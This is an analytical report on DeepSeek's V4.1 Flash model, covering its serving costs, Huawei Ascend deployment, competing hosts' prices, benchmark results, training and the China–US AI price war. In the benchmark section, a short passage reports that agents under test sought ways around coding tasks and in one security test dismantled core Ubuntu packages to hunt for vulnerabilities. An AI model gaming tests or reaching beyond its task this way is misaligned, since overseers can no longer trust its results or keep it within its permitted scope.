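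DeepSeek was more open about its earlier models. In 2025 it published one day's figures for V3 and R1, The Decoder reported. Costs were $87,072, based on a rent of $2 per chip-hour, and theoretical revenue was $562,027, or 545% more. DeepSeek said actual revenue was substantially lower because use on the web and in the app was free and developers paid less off-peak, according to Capital Brief. The theoretical revenue comes to about $13 per chip-hour, a third of the new figure, though the newer chips are probably faster and more expensive.

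Training and research are a separate expense. 腾讯科技 cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that OpenAI spent $8.3 billion on computing for research and development in 2025 and $8.0 billion on serving its models. A company that spends about as much on research as on serving could earn a healthy margin on every request and still lose money overall. DeepSeek may be in the same position, with customers covering the cost of running the current model and investors paying for new ones.

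### Running the model on Huawei's chips

DeepSeek also serves V4.1 Flash on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips, which may lower its costs further. On December 1 it released the code for serving the model on these chips. It said the system already handled substantial live traffic, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), but it did not disclose what share of its traffic this was.

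The figures cover two hours on one type of machine. Requests averaged about 98,000 input tokens. The first token of the answer arrived within 277 milliseconds for half of the requests and within 459 milliseconds for 90%, and each user then received about 138 tokens per second. If these figures are typical, slow service no longer explains the low price. But the short wait depends on the cache, which already held 97.2% of the input.

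赵 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek揭秘！昇腾每卡每小时挣118元* that an Ascend chip earns 117.9 yuan ($17.60) per hour at 80% load and off-peak prices. DeepSeek compared this with 318.1 yuan for an unnamed rival, which 赵 infers is Nvidia's B200 or GB200. The Ascend earns 37% as much, so it lowers DeepSeek's costs only if it costs less than 37% as much to own and run. 中财网 puts the monthly rent of an Ascend machine at 90,000 yuan, or 27% of the rent for a B200 machine. If both machines have the same number of chips, the Ascend is the better value, but the source is too weak to confirm this.

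The comparison also depends on how busy the chips are. A contributor to 钛媒体 calculates in *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍* that the Ascend trails the Nvidia chip by 7% with 8 simultaneous users and by 64% with 256. Serving many users at once makes a model cheaper to run, but it also widens the Nvidia chip's lead.

*DeepSeek：昇腾每小时118元，国产算力大模型全链条跑通* (大G看科技, 2026) uses the Ascend figures to argue that the cache-hit price is not a subsidy. An Ascend chip can process 93.7 million new input tokens per hour, which sell for 94 yuan. If 97.2% of the input hits the cache, the same chip can process 3.35 billion tokens per hour, which sell for 159 yuan. Cached tokens sell for one-fiftieth of the price of new ones, but the chip handles almost 36 times as many tokens in total.

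This increase is calculated from the hit rate (1 / 0.028 = 35.7), not measured separately, and assumes that a cache hit takes no chip time. The useful number is the extra 65 yuan per hour, which has to cover the cost of storing the cache and reading about 2.9 terabytes of it. That is probably enough, but nobody outside DeepSeek can confirm it without knowing the storage costs.

大G看科技 also notes that the 80% load is an assumption. The two hours fell in a peak period, when DeepSeek charges double, so actual billing may have been higher than stated. At night, though, demand may fall well below 80%. DeepSeek dealt with this in 2025 by moving idle machines to research and training.

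### What other hosts charge

Other hosts' prices provide a check that doesn't depend on DeepSeek's own figures. On October 8, 2026, the comparison site ModelIndex listed 31 providers on its page *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*. The table shows some of them, with the cost at each of the agent session from the section on prices (50 million cached tokens, 2 million new input tokens and 0.5 million output tokens). ModelIndex measured the speeds but had no speed data for DeepSeek or Decart.

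| Host | Cache hit | New input | Output | Agent session | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInfra | $0.004 | $0.14 | $0.42 | $0.69 | 145 |
| StreamLake | $0.003 | $0.144 | $0.576 | $0.73 | 119 |
| DeepSeek, off-peak | $0.003 | $0.15 | $0.60 | $0.75 | – |
| Morph | $0.01 | $0.023 | $0.424 | $0.76 | 52 |
| GMICloud | $0.004 | $0.18 | $0.72 | $0.92 | 157 |
| Decart | $0.018 | $0.09 | $0.18 | $1.17 | – |
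| Fireworks | $0.006 | $0.30 | $1.20 | $1.50 | 48 |
| CoreWeave | $0.03 | $0.20 | $0.65 | $2.23 | 189 |
| Modal | $0.03 | $0.30 | $1.20 | $2.70 | 170 |

Eight hosts on the page charged less than DeepSeek's off-peak price for both new input and output, but none listed a lower price for cache hits. DeepSeek's price advantage is therefore in cached input, which is consistent with its having built a very large storage system for it. This matters a lot for agents. Decart charges less than a third of DeepSeek's output price, but the agent session costs over 50% more there.

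DeepInfra is the best evidence that the price is sustainable, because it is both cheap and fast. But its prices were much higher at launch, at $0.30 for new input, $1.20 for output and $0.06 for cache hits, so the same session would have cost $4.20. Within a month it had cut the cache-hit price to a fifteenth of that rate. Better software may explain part of the cut, but competition with DeepSeek probably explains much of it. DeepInfra has also raised $107 million from investors, so it too could afford to sell at a loss.

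Many hosts seem to base their prices on DeepSeek's rather than on their own costs. For both new input and output, GMICloud charges exactly 1.2 times DeepSeek's off-peak price, Novita 1.3 times, Phala 1.4 times and DigitalOcean 1.5 times. Several others, including Baidu and Fireworks, charge exactly DeepSeek's peak price. StreamLake charges 4% less than DeepSeek's off-peak price. If DeepSeek did sell below cost, hosts that copied its prices would too, so similar prices are weaker evidence than they seem that DeepSeek's price covers its costs.

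The lowest prices are probably temporary discounts, because they change much faster than the cost of running a model does. According to overfeed.news, the price listed on OpenRouter for new input to the October version moved between $0.02 and $0.15 over ten days in November.

Hosts may also save money by compressing the model further, which can make its answers worse. ModelIndex labels some versions as four-bit and others as eight-bit, but these labels don't show whether a host has done this, because DeepSeek's own download already stores most expert weights in four bits and most other weights in eight, according to vLLM.

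### Why small operators may not reach the same cost

At launch, DeepSeek invited companies planning a deployment with 2,000 GPUs and a storage cluster to get in touch. This is about the size of its own cluster as estimated above, and its low costs depend partly on that scale. 卜 reports that DeepSeek runs prefill on ordinary eight-chip servers but spreads decode across groups of 64 to 128 closely connected chips. Each chip then holds only a few experts and receives tokens for them from very many conversations. A small host doesn't have enough users to fill such batches.

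The published software doesn't eliminate the gap either. 刘 (2026) notes in *一张卡每小时收入38美元！DeepSeek开源推理框架并披露账本* that DeepInfer lacks the systems that store the KV cache, run prefill and decode on separate machines, and spread requests across copies of the model. A company that uses DeepInfer has to build or buy these. 腾讯科技 adds that DeepSeek left out some parts because they are closely tied to its internal systems, so a company that downloads DeepInfer and rents chips should not expect to earn $38 per chip-hour.

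## How capable is the model?

V4.1 Flash roughly matches Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at everyday coding and office work, but falls well behind them on the hardest tasks. It has about a third as many parameters as V4 Pro and recalls fewer facts, but beats it on every agent test for which DeepSeek published both models' scores. In October, an updated version ranked second among large open models on an independent index.

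### DeepSeek's own results

In its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, DeepSeek compares the model with six others on 19 tests. V4.1 Flash ran at maximum effort, the setting that makes it reason longest. The table shows some of the scores, out of 100.

| Test | V4.1 Flash | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GLM-5.3 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 (software engineering) | 74.2 | 74.0 | 73.0 | 66.9 | 62.7 |
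| AutomationBench (workflows in business software) | 54.8 | 50.3 | 45.8 | 48.8 | 43.2 |
| Agents' Last Exam (general agent tasks) | 31.8 | 28.6 | 26.7 | 28.5 | 25.7 |
| NL2Repo-Bench (writing a whole repository from a description) | 65.4 | 75.3 | 56.8 | 58.0 | 61.5 |
| ProgramBench (rebuilding programs from scratch) | 20.3 | 37.0 | 23.0 | 19.0 | 15.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 90.9 | 93.4 | 94.1 | 88.1 | 92.4 |
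| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields) | 36.8 | 56.3 | 44.5 | 42.0* | 42.7* |

*Text-only questions, on which V4.1 Flash scored 39.1.

V4.1 Flash has the highest score on the first three tests. Its 0.2-point lead over Opus 5 on DeepSWE is too small to mean much, since its own score varied by 1.4 points across four versions of a single agent harness.

DeepSeek's own figures don't support its claim to match the leading closed models on the vast majority of benchmarks. V4.1 Flash beats Opus 5 on 5 of the 15 tests for which both have scores, and GPT-5.6 Sol on 7 of 16. If a deficit of up to three points counts as a match, the totals rise to 7 of 15 and 9 of 16.

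The claim that the model can complete over 95% of real-world tasks also looks overstated. V4.1 Flash failed 45% of the business workflows in AutomationBench, though it still had the best score of all the models. Benchmark designers choose difficult tasks, so the failure rate in ordinary use should be lower, but nothing in these results suggests it is as low as 5%.

On three image tests, V4.1 Flash beat Kimi K3 by 4 to 11 points and trailed Opus 5 by 3 to 5. It scored 78.9 on Chartography, which tests how well models read professional charts, compared with 84.0 for Opus 5 and 79.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On BabyVision, a test of visual reasoning, it narrowly beat GPT-5.6 Sol, 89.6 to 88.9.

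### How harder tests change the ranking

Terminal-Bench tests whether an agent can complete tasks on a computer's command line. DeepSeek ran three versions of it, and the models' scores differ much more on the newer ones.

| | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal-Bench 3.0 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.1 | 43.3 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.8 | 34.4 | 39.9 |
| GLM-5.3 | 88.2 | 28.3 | 37.9 |
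| V4.1 Flash | 90.6 | 30.0 | 31.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 88.3 | 17.7 | 12.6 |
| V4 Pro | 87.9 | 11.8 | 12.4 |
| V4 Flash | 82.7 | 7.6 | 7.0 |

V4.1 Flash comes first on version 2.1, but six of the seven models score within three points of each other, so the test hardly distinguishes between them. On version 4.0, Opus 5 solves two-thirds more tasks than V4.1 Flash, and the open model GLM-5.3 also does better than V4.1 Flash.

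The older test also understates how much DeepSeek has improved its models. V4.1 Flash leads V4 Pro by less than three points on version 2.1 but solves two and a half times as many tasks on version 4.0.

### Which models DeepSeek left out

DeepSeek's comparison has no scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which was already available. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis* lists an evaluation of it dated September 3, a week before V4.1 Flash came out. A week is a short time to run 19 tests on a new model, but the omission matters because the headline on Franzen's launch article said the benchmarks eclipsed Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which was no longer OpenAI's newest model.

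DeepSeek does mention GPT-6 Astra in its conclusion, where it gives that model and Anthropic's Fable 5 as examples of top models. It says V4.1 Flash comes close to them and feels much the same in daily use, but that a gap remains on the most challenging tasks. It also warns that similar benchmark scores do not mean the model matches the best closed systems on difficult reasoning and unusual cases. This claim is much more cautious than the one about the vast majority of benchmarks, and the Terminal-Bench 4.0 results support it.

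DeepSeek lists no closed-model scores for comparison with two of V4.1 Flash's best results. The model reached a rating of 3471 on DeepSeek's internal version of Codeforces, a programming contest, but DeepSeek gives ratings only for its own models. On MathArena Apex, a set of very hard mathematics problems, V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3 both scored 65.6%, and DeepSeek lists no score for Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

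To stop agents from cheating on the coding tests, DeepSeek also restricted internet access and deleted each project's Git history, the record of past changes, which can contain the solution. DeepSeek still saw agents look for ways around the tasks. In one security test, they took apart core packages of the Ubuntu operating system to find vulnerabilities. DeepSeek doesn't say how often this happened or whether it affected the scores.

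### Why the model recalls fewer facts than V4 Pro

DeepSeek also tested the base models, which have not been through post-training. It says V4.1 Flash is fully on par with its predecessors at this stage, but V4.1 Flash trailed V4 Pro on 12 of 16 text tests. Six of those 12 gaps were 1.4 points or less. The table includes the largest differences in both directions.

| Base-model test | V4 Flash | V4.1 Flash | V4 Pro |
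|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short programs) | 69.5 | 79.4 | 76.8 |
| BigCodeBench (more complex programs) | 56.8 | 60.6 | 59.2 |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 57.4 | 61.1 | 64.5 |
| MGSM (school mathematics in several languages) | 85.7 | 80.2 | 84.4 |
| MultiLoKo (local knowledge in 31 languages) | 42.6 | 45.5 | 50.9 |
| LongBench-V2 (questions about long texts) | 44.7 | 45.2 | 51.5 |
| SimpleQA-Verified (short factual questions) | 30.1 | 42.3 | 55.2 |

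V4.1 Flash is slightly better than V4 Pro at programming but much worse at recalling facts, most likely because it is a smaller model. A model has to store each isolated fact, such as a person's date of birth, in its parameters, whereas it can use the same programming pattern in thousands of tasks. The SimpleQA-Verified scores rise with model size, and V4.1 Flash's Engram tables did not close the gap to V4 Pro. The models' training data also differed, so size may not be the only cause.

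Size could also explain the lower LongBench-V2 score, as could the smaller KV cache. The two multilingual tests suggest that companies working in languages other than English and Chinese should be cautious. On MGSM, V4.1 Flash did worse than even the older V4 Flash.

Tools can make up for much of the missing knowledge. V4.1 Flash scored 36.8 on Humanity's Last Exam without tools and 63.9 with them, while Opus 5 improved only from 56.3 to 63.6. A company that wants factual answers from V4.1 Flash would therefore do better to give it a source to search.

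DeepSeek also measured, in bits per byte, how well each base model predicted text from the company's own work, including internal documents, private code and academic material. V4.1 Flash did better than both V4 models on every set, and DeepSeek puts the improvement at 5% to 10%. Private text is unlikely to have leaked into the training data, which is an advantage over public benchmarks, but nobody outside DeepSeek can repeat the test.

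### How DeepSeek trained the model

The base model trails V4 Pro on most tests, but the finished model beats V4 Pro on every agent test with scores for both. This suggests that much of the improvement came from post-training. DeepSeek attributes the improvement to the data and says it introduced no new post-training algorithms.

For the base model, DeepSeek filtered out text by weaker AI models and poor machine translations, and added more recent code. It used seven tokens of text-only data for every token of data that included images. For post-training, it built an automated system that produces practice tasks for agents:

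1. One agent takes a public repository or a coding session recorded by DeepSeek's staff or partners, and designs a task with checks for a correct solution.
2. Another sets up the task on an isolated machine and removes anything that would give away the solution.
3. Several agents attempt the task.
4. An inspector reviews their attempts for errors, unclear instructions and opportunities to cheat.
5. If the task fails the inspection, a repair agent fixes it and the system checks it again.

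DeepSeek then trained the model on these tasks with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. In the last stage, the model learned to imitate more than 40 teacher models, using the best available teacher for each subject.

DeepSeek tracked the model's scores on DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench during this training. If it also used those scores to choose between versions, the final results on these tests would somewhat overstate the model's ability. The same training would probably help a larger model too, so V4.1 Flash's lead over V4 Pro doesn't show that size no longer matters.

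### What the effort setting does

The effort setting is a number from 1 to 100 in the model's instructions, and a higher number makes the model reason for longer. DeepSeek's API offers three levels: low (50), high (75) and max (100).

During reinforcement learning, the model wrote several answers to each problem at several effort levels. DeepSeek deducted points for long reasoning, with a larger deduction per token at low effort:

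deduction = min(*C*, *k*(*b*) × reasoning tokens / *L*)

*k*(*b*) = *k*₀ × e^(−(*b* − *b*₀)/*τ*)

Here *b* is the effort level, *b*₀ is the lowest level used in training, *L* is a reference length and *C* is the maximum deduction. The constant *k*₀ sets the deduction at the lowest level, and *τ* sets how quickly it shrinks as effort rises. If *τ* were 25, raising the effort by 25 would cut the deduction per token to 37% of its previous value. DeepSeek compared each answer only with others at the same effort level, so it never judged a long answer at level 100 against a short one at level 25.

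DeepSeek chose this formula because each additional token of reasoning usually helps less than the one before. If that benefit shrinks exponentially, the best length grows by about the same number of tokens for each extra point of effort. Users can therefore choose effort levels between those used in training and get answers of intermediate length.

| | Effort 25 | Effort 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of eight reasoning tests | 67.1% | 76.3% |
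| DeepSWE v1.1 | 66.0% | 74.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 82.4% | 90.6% |

These gains take about 2.5 times as many output tokens. An effort level of 60 to 80 gives most of the improvement and uses less than half as many tokens as the maximum. The final step to 100 makes agent runs 1.6 to 1.8 times as long for little further gain. DeepSeek recommends the maximum only for the hardest tasks.

The extra reasoning helps more on some problems than on others. On MathArena Apex, raising the effort from 25 to 100 increased the average answer length from 29,100 to 86,100 tokens and the share of correct answers from 25.3% to 65.6%. At DeepSeek's off-peak output price, each attempt costs 1.7 cents at the lower setting and 5.2 cents at the higher one, but the cost per correct answer rises only from 6.9 to 7.9 cents because more attempts succeed. On GPQA Diamond, using at least twice as many tokens improved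 the score by only 1.3 points.

More effort does not always make agents more accurate. In DeepSeek's tests with three agent harnesses, output grew steadily with effort, but most of the accuracy curves had plateaus and dips. Lower effort settings are also likely to score lower than the results in DeepSeek's main comparison. At effort 25, for example, V4.1 Flash scores slightly below GLM-5.3's 66.9 on DeepSWE.

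### Using several agents at once

DeepSeek also tried having several copies of the model work as a team. A lead agent hands out tasks, and its teammates send messages and edit the same files. DeepSeek compared teams with single agents under the same time limits.

Teams of agents succeeded in 30.0% of attempts on 172 ProgramBench tasks, compared with 20.4% for single agents, with eight hours for each attempt. On FrontierSWE v2, a harder set of programming tasks with a 20-hour limit, teams scored 32.9% and single agents 28.2%. DeepSeek calls these results preliminary. It compared the best team setups it had found with the best single-agent setups. It limited time but not tokens, so the teams may have cost considerably more to run.

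### What independent tests found at launch

DeepSeek said in its launch announcement that tests by several parties put V4.1 Flash ahead of V4 Pro on performance, cost and speed. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines several tests into one score called the Intelligence Index. V4.1 Flash scored 40 on launch day, more than V4 Pro, and cost about a quarter as much per token, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beats the 1.6T Pro model* (2026). Franzen reported that early outside tests pointed to good value for money rather than a clear lead in ability.

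V4.1 Flash needed less improvement to beat V4 Pro than the difference in size suggests. On an earlier version of the index, V4 Pro's August release scored only slightly higher than V4 Flash and about 10 points lower than the best closed models, according to DeepLearning.AI's *deepseek v4 pro gets refreshed*.

The score of 40 can't be compared with the 50 that Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 (max)* gives the older model, because the two scores come from different versions of the index. V4 Flash was scored on version 4.1, which included Terminal-Bench 2.1. Three days before V4.1 Flash came out, Artificial Analysis introduced version 4.3, which replaced that test with the much harder Terminal-Bench 4.0. In DeepSeek's own tests, V4 Flash scored 82.7 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 7.0 on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

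### The October 17 update

TechNode reported that DeepSeek's update improved reasoning, coding, agent tasks and visual understanding (*DeepSeek releases V4.1 Flash-1017 with stronger coding and agent capabilities*, 2026). DeepSeek said the new version completes tasks faster (Riley, *DeepSeek releases updated V4.1-Flash model it says completes tasks faster*, 2026). The Information called the improvements significant and said they brought the model closer to the frontier (*DeepSeek’s Upgraded V4.1-Flash Model Shakes Up AI Industry*).

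Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (max)* gives the update a score of 45, five points more than the launch version. Part of the increase may come from small changes to the index, which had reached version 4.3.2 by then. The update ranked second among 121 open models with more than 150 billion parameters, whose median score was 19. It generated 230 tokens per second, compared with a median of 78.

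However, the update generated 210 million tokens to complete the tests, 50% more than the median, which partly offsets its low price. It cost 26 cents per task, ranking only 21st of 43 comparable models on cost. Artificial Analysis used DeepSeek's peak prices, so each task would cost about 13 cents off-peak.

The model also does well in real use. Arena, a site that ranks AI models, placed it first among open models and 11th overall for agent tasks, using data from 7,498 user sessions with the update, according to DoNews' *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash登顶Agent Arena开源模型榜首* (2026). The median task cost about 18 cents, and Arena found no model that was both better and cheaper. DoNews notes that an AI model wrote its report, so the details may contain errors.

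Both rankings date from October. AI companies have released stronger models since then, so V4.1 Flash probably ranked lower overall by early December.

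## Did the release intensify the China–US price war?

The release probably added some pressure on prices, but it did not start the price war. OpenAI had cut the price of its cheapest model by 80% six weeks before V4.1 Flash came out. The clearest case of price matching after the release was between two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic.

In a price war, rivals cut prices in response to one another. Falling prices alone don't prove a price war, because models get cheaper to run as chips and software improve, and a company may pass on those savings without looking at its competitors. A cut is better evidence if it comes soon after a rival's and matches or slightly undercuts the rival's price.

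### Price changes from July to December

The table lists prices per million tokens of new input and output. OpenAI's July prices come from its *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026), and Google's from its own documentation. Xiaomi's come from price comparisons in two articles by Franzen, the launch-day article and the later *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (2026).

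| Date in 2026 | Company | Change (input / output) |
|---|---|---|
| July 30 | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Luna falls from $1 / $6 to $0.20 / $1.20, and GPT-5.6 Terra falls 20% to $2 / $12 |
| Mid-August | Anthropic | Cancels a price rise for Claude Sonnet 5, which stays at $2 / $10 |
| August 17 | DeepSeek | V4 Flash rises from $0.14 / $0.28 to $0.22 / $0.66 off-peak and $0.44 / $1.32 at peak |
| August 21 | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol falls from $5 / $30 to $4 / $20 as a promotion |
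| September 2 | Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash starts at $0.75 / $3.75, a price that lasts until December 31 |
| **September 10** | **DeepSeek** | **V4.1 Flash starts at $0.15 / $0.60 off-peak and $0.30 / $1.20 at peak** |
| By September 22 | Xiaomi | MiMo-V2.6-Pro costs $0.435 / $0.87, while its predecessor cost at least $1 / $3 |
| September 22 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Luna starts at $0.10 / $0.50 and GPT-6 Sol at $2 / $10, at most half the price of the GPT-5.6 versions |
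| October 7 | Anthropic | Claude Haiku 5.5 starts at $0.10 / $0.50 for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, while its predecessor cost $1 / $5 |
| December 1 | Google | Gemini 4 Argon's introductory price of $2 / $10 is due to double |

No company in the table appears to have named DeepSeek as its reason for cutting prices. OpenAI attributed its cuts to greater efficiency in July, and to better caching and inference (running the model) in September. In its September announcement, OpenAI compared GPT-6 Sol with Anthropic's models, according to *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%* (2026).

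### Pressure from China before September

Chinese companies were already undercutting each other in the spring. After DeepSeek made its discount on V4 Pro permanent in May, Xiaomi followed, and in mid-June Tencent's cloud business halved its prices for MiniMax-M3, a model from the Chinese company MiniMax. The Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times' *Global AI token prices plunge as technology improves* (2026) noted that prices had risen earlier in the year and that the cuts began in China. Analysts quoted in Jiang's *AI for less* (2026) expected more cuts because the models were becoming more alike in ability and cheaper to run.

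American companies were under pressure by July. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported that cheap Chinese open-weight models were pushing OpenAI and Anthropic to justify their higher prices. In early August, *中美AI大模型竞争加剧* (2026), from the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, described price cuts by the major AI companies as a response to Kimi K3 and V4 Flash. In *OpenAI cuts price of GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra*, Constellation Research expected pressure from American open models as well.

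The efficiency gains OpenAI quantified are too small to explain its July price cut. It said it had cut the cost of serving its model by 20% and made token generation over 15% more efficient. If those are separate gains, cost per token falls by about 30% (0.8 / 1.15 ≈ 0.70), but Luna's price fell by 80%. OpenAI also credited years of earlier improvements, but it already had most of those when it set Luna's original price three weeks before the cut. The original price therefore probably included a large margin that OpenAI gave up, and competition is a likely reason.

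Customers were also looking for cheaper models. 华侨网's *中国AI把价格打下来，美国巨头一口气降80%* (2026), a summary of an August 14 Financial Times report, says that DoorDash and Airbnb had begun using Chinese models to control costs. It also cites an index by the data company Silicon Data showing that the prices customers paid for the main American companies' models had fallen by almost a quarter since mid-July. Liu's *China’s AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* (2026) counts Anthropic's cancelled price rise among the effects of Chinese competition.

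US companies also put pressure on Chinese ones. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported an industry view that OpenAI was using its scale and infrastructure to squeeze competitors that depend on other companies' computing power (*오픈AI발 가격 경쟁에 중국 LLM도 가세...상용화 역량이 성패 가른다*, 2026). DeepSeek, meanwhile, raised its prices, and from August 17 until the September cut, V4 Flash cost more at peak times than GPT-5.6 Luna for both new input and output. The cut may therefore have been partly a response to OpenAI, although DeepSeek attributed it to the new design.

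### What followed the release

The best candidate for a direct American response is GPT-6 Luna, which came out twelve days after V4.1 Flash. Its predecessor cost more than V4.1 Flash's off-peak price for both new input and output, and Luna costs less for both. OpenAI cut Luna's output price to $0.50, while exactly halving the other three prices of Sol and Luna. An exact halving would have made Luna's output price $0.60, the same as DeepSeek's off-peak price.

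That could be a coincidence. Luna's output price of $0.50 is five times its input price, the same ratio as for Sol. OpenAI had also cut prices twice in the previous two months, so a third cut with a new generation of models needs no special explanation. An OpenAI spokesperson told Franzen that the new prices were permanent, which suggests that OpenAI expected to be able to afford them.

Anthropic's response to OpenAI is much clearer. Fifteen days after GPT-6 Luna came out, Haiku 5.5 matched its basic prices for new input, cached input and output. Rijo's *Anthropic Haiku 5.5 costs 90% less than 4.5* (2026) reported that Anthropic also halved the price of cached input for Claude Sonnet 5.5 that day, to $0.10 per million tokens. According to 凤凰网's *Haiku 5.5发布，Anthropic开始撒钱* (2026), this matched the price for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. The article also gives a motive unrelated to China: Anthropic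 wanted to grow quickly before its imminent share listing.

DeepSeek may have indirectly influenced Sonnet's new price for cached input, since its launch drew attention to cached-input pricing. But the new price is still 33 times DeepSeek's off-peak rate, so Anthropic wasn't trying to match it.

Most Chinese competitors did not react immediately. The prices of MiniMax-M3, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and LongCat-2.0, a model from the delivery company Meituan, were the same in Franzen's two comparisons, made twelve days apart. LongCat's promotional price and MiniMax-M3's standard price already equalled V4.1 Flash's peak price on launch day, so DeepSeek may have been matching them. The exception was Xiaomi, which priced its new MiMo-V2.6-Flash at $0.14 for input and $0.28 for output, exactly what DeepSeek had charged for V4 Flash until mid-August.

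Tencent develops its own models but is also an investor in DeepSeek, so it is not a typical competitor. 刘 reported that Tencent's AI division commented at the launch that open source beats private.

The release most directly affected the companies that host DeepSeek's model. DeepInfra, for example, soon cut its launch prices sharply. The hosts all sell the same weights, so customers have little reason to pay one more than another. The same kind of competition affects older models. On OpenRouter, the listed price of the July version of V4 Flash changed 42 times in the 91 days to November 26, according to overfeed.news.

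Google's prices are due to rise. Gemini 4 Argon's introductory price ends on November 30, according to Google's *What's new in Gemini 4 Argon*, and Google's price list shows the prices of Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.6 Flash doubling on January 1, 2027. tbreak reported that Google had set the Gemini 3.8 Flash price before DeepSeek's release, and Franzen's September 22 comparison still gave the same end date for that price.

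### Cheap models and flagship models

V4.1 Flash competes with several small models at similar list prices and with flagships that cost at least 20 times as much on launch day. The table shows list prices for new input and output on September 22, except for Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 5, whose prices are from September 10. The last column shows each price as a multiple of V4.1 Flash's off-peak price.

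| Model | Country | New input | Output | Multiple of V4.1 Flash (input / output) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3, Contributor tier (Meta) | US | $0.10 | $0.20 | 0.7 / 0.3 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash (Xiaomi) | China | $0.14 | $0.28 | 0.9 / 0.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | US | $0.10 | $0.50 | 0.7 / 0.8 |
| **V4.1 Flash, off-peak** | **China** | **$0.15** | **$0.60** | **1 / 1** |
| MiniMax-M3 | China | $0.30 | $1.20 | 2 / 2 |
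| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | US | $0.75 | $3.75 | 5 / 6 |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | China | $1.40 | $4.40 | 9 / 7 |
| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | China | $2.00 | $6.00 | 13 / 10 |
| GPT-6 Sol (OpenAI) | US | $2.00 | $10.00 | 13 / 17 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | China | $3.00 | $15.00 | 20 / 25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | US | $4.00 | $20.00 | 27 / 33 |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | US | $5.00 | $25.00 | 33 / 42 |

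At DeepSeek's peak prices, the multiples are half as large. Both China and the US have cheap and expensive models. Kimi K3 costs more than GPT-6 Sol, and Meta's Contributor tier costs less than any Chinese model in the table. Meta charges $1.25 and $4.25 for the same model in its standard tier, so the Contributor tier presumably comes with conditions.

List prices for new text leave out cached input, which matters most for agents. The table below applies current prices to the agent session used earlier, with 50 million cached tokens, 2 million new input tokens and 0.5 million output tokens. The first column assumes many short prompts, and the second assumes prompts of 500,000 tokens or more.

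| Model | Prompts under 100,000 tokens | Prompts of 500,000 tokens or more |
|---|---|---|
| V4.1 Flash, off-peak | $0.75 | $0.75 |
| V4.1 Flash, peak | $1.50 | $1.50 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.95 | $1.78 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.95 | $4.75 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | $2.50 | $2.50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $7.13 | $7.13 |

OpenAI and Anthropic charge more for long prompts, with thresholds of 272,000 tokens for Luna and 100,000 for Haiku (Willison 2026, *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*). Above these thresholds, Luna costs $0.20 and $0.75, and Haiku costs $0.50 and $2.50. The table assumes that the price of cached input rises in the same proportion as that of new input. The $0.95 given earlier for Luna is therefore too low for an agent that resends a 500,000-token block, and V4.1 Flash is cheaper than Luna for such work even at peak. The Gemini figures exclude Google's hourly charge for storing a cache.

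The cheap models also differ in ability. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Haiku 5.5 scored 39.2% and GPT-6 Luna 16.4%, according to Anthropic, while the launch version of V4.1 Flash scored 31.2%, according to DeepSeek. Haiku reached its score at maximum effort and scored about 20% at its default setting, according to 华尔街见闻's *价格暴降90%，多项测试超GPT-6 Luna！Anthropic最便宜模型来了*.

Haiku scored 43 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index and cost 21 cents per task. The October update of V4.1 Flash scored 45 and cost 26 cents per task at peak prices, or about 13 cents off-peak. So by early October, a company could buy similar ability at a similar price from an American supplier, at least for work with short prompts.

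### Why flagship makers may not match the price

A company that cut its price to a twentieth would have to sell 20 times as many tokens to earn the same revenue, and would need far more chips to produce them. Some of its customers would have paid the old price. They still have a reason to on the hardest tasks, where Claude Opus 5 does much better than V4.1 Flash. The agent session costs about $47 more on Opus 5, which is worth paying if the better model saves a programmer about an hour of fixing code.

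On the day in July that OpenAI cut the price of Luna by 80%, it also offered its top model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at up to 2.5 times the normal speed for twice the price. An industry insider quoted in the Financial Times report described the American strategy as cutting prices in the middle of the market and maintaining them at the top.

Makers of flagship models can also compete by selling a cheap model alongside the expensive one. OpenAI suggests using GPT-6 Sol to plan a coding task and Luna to carry out the well-defined parts. If Luna handles 90% of the tokens and Sol the rest, the average price per million tokens is $0.29 for new input and $1.45 for output. That is close to V4.1 Flash's peak prices, and OpenAI doesn't have to cut Sol's price to get there.

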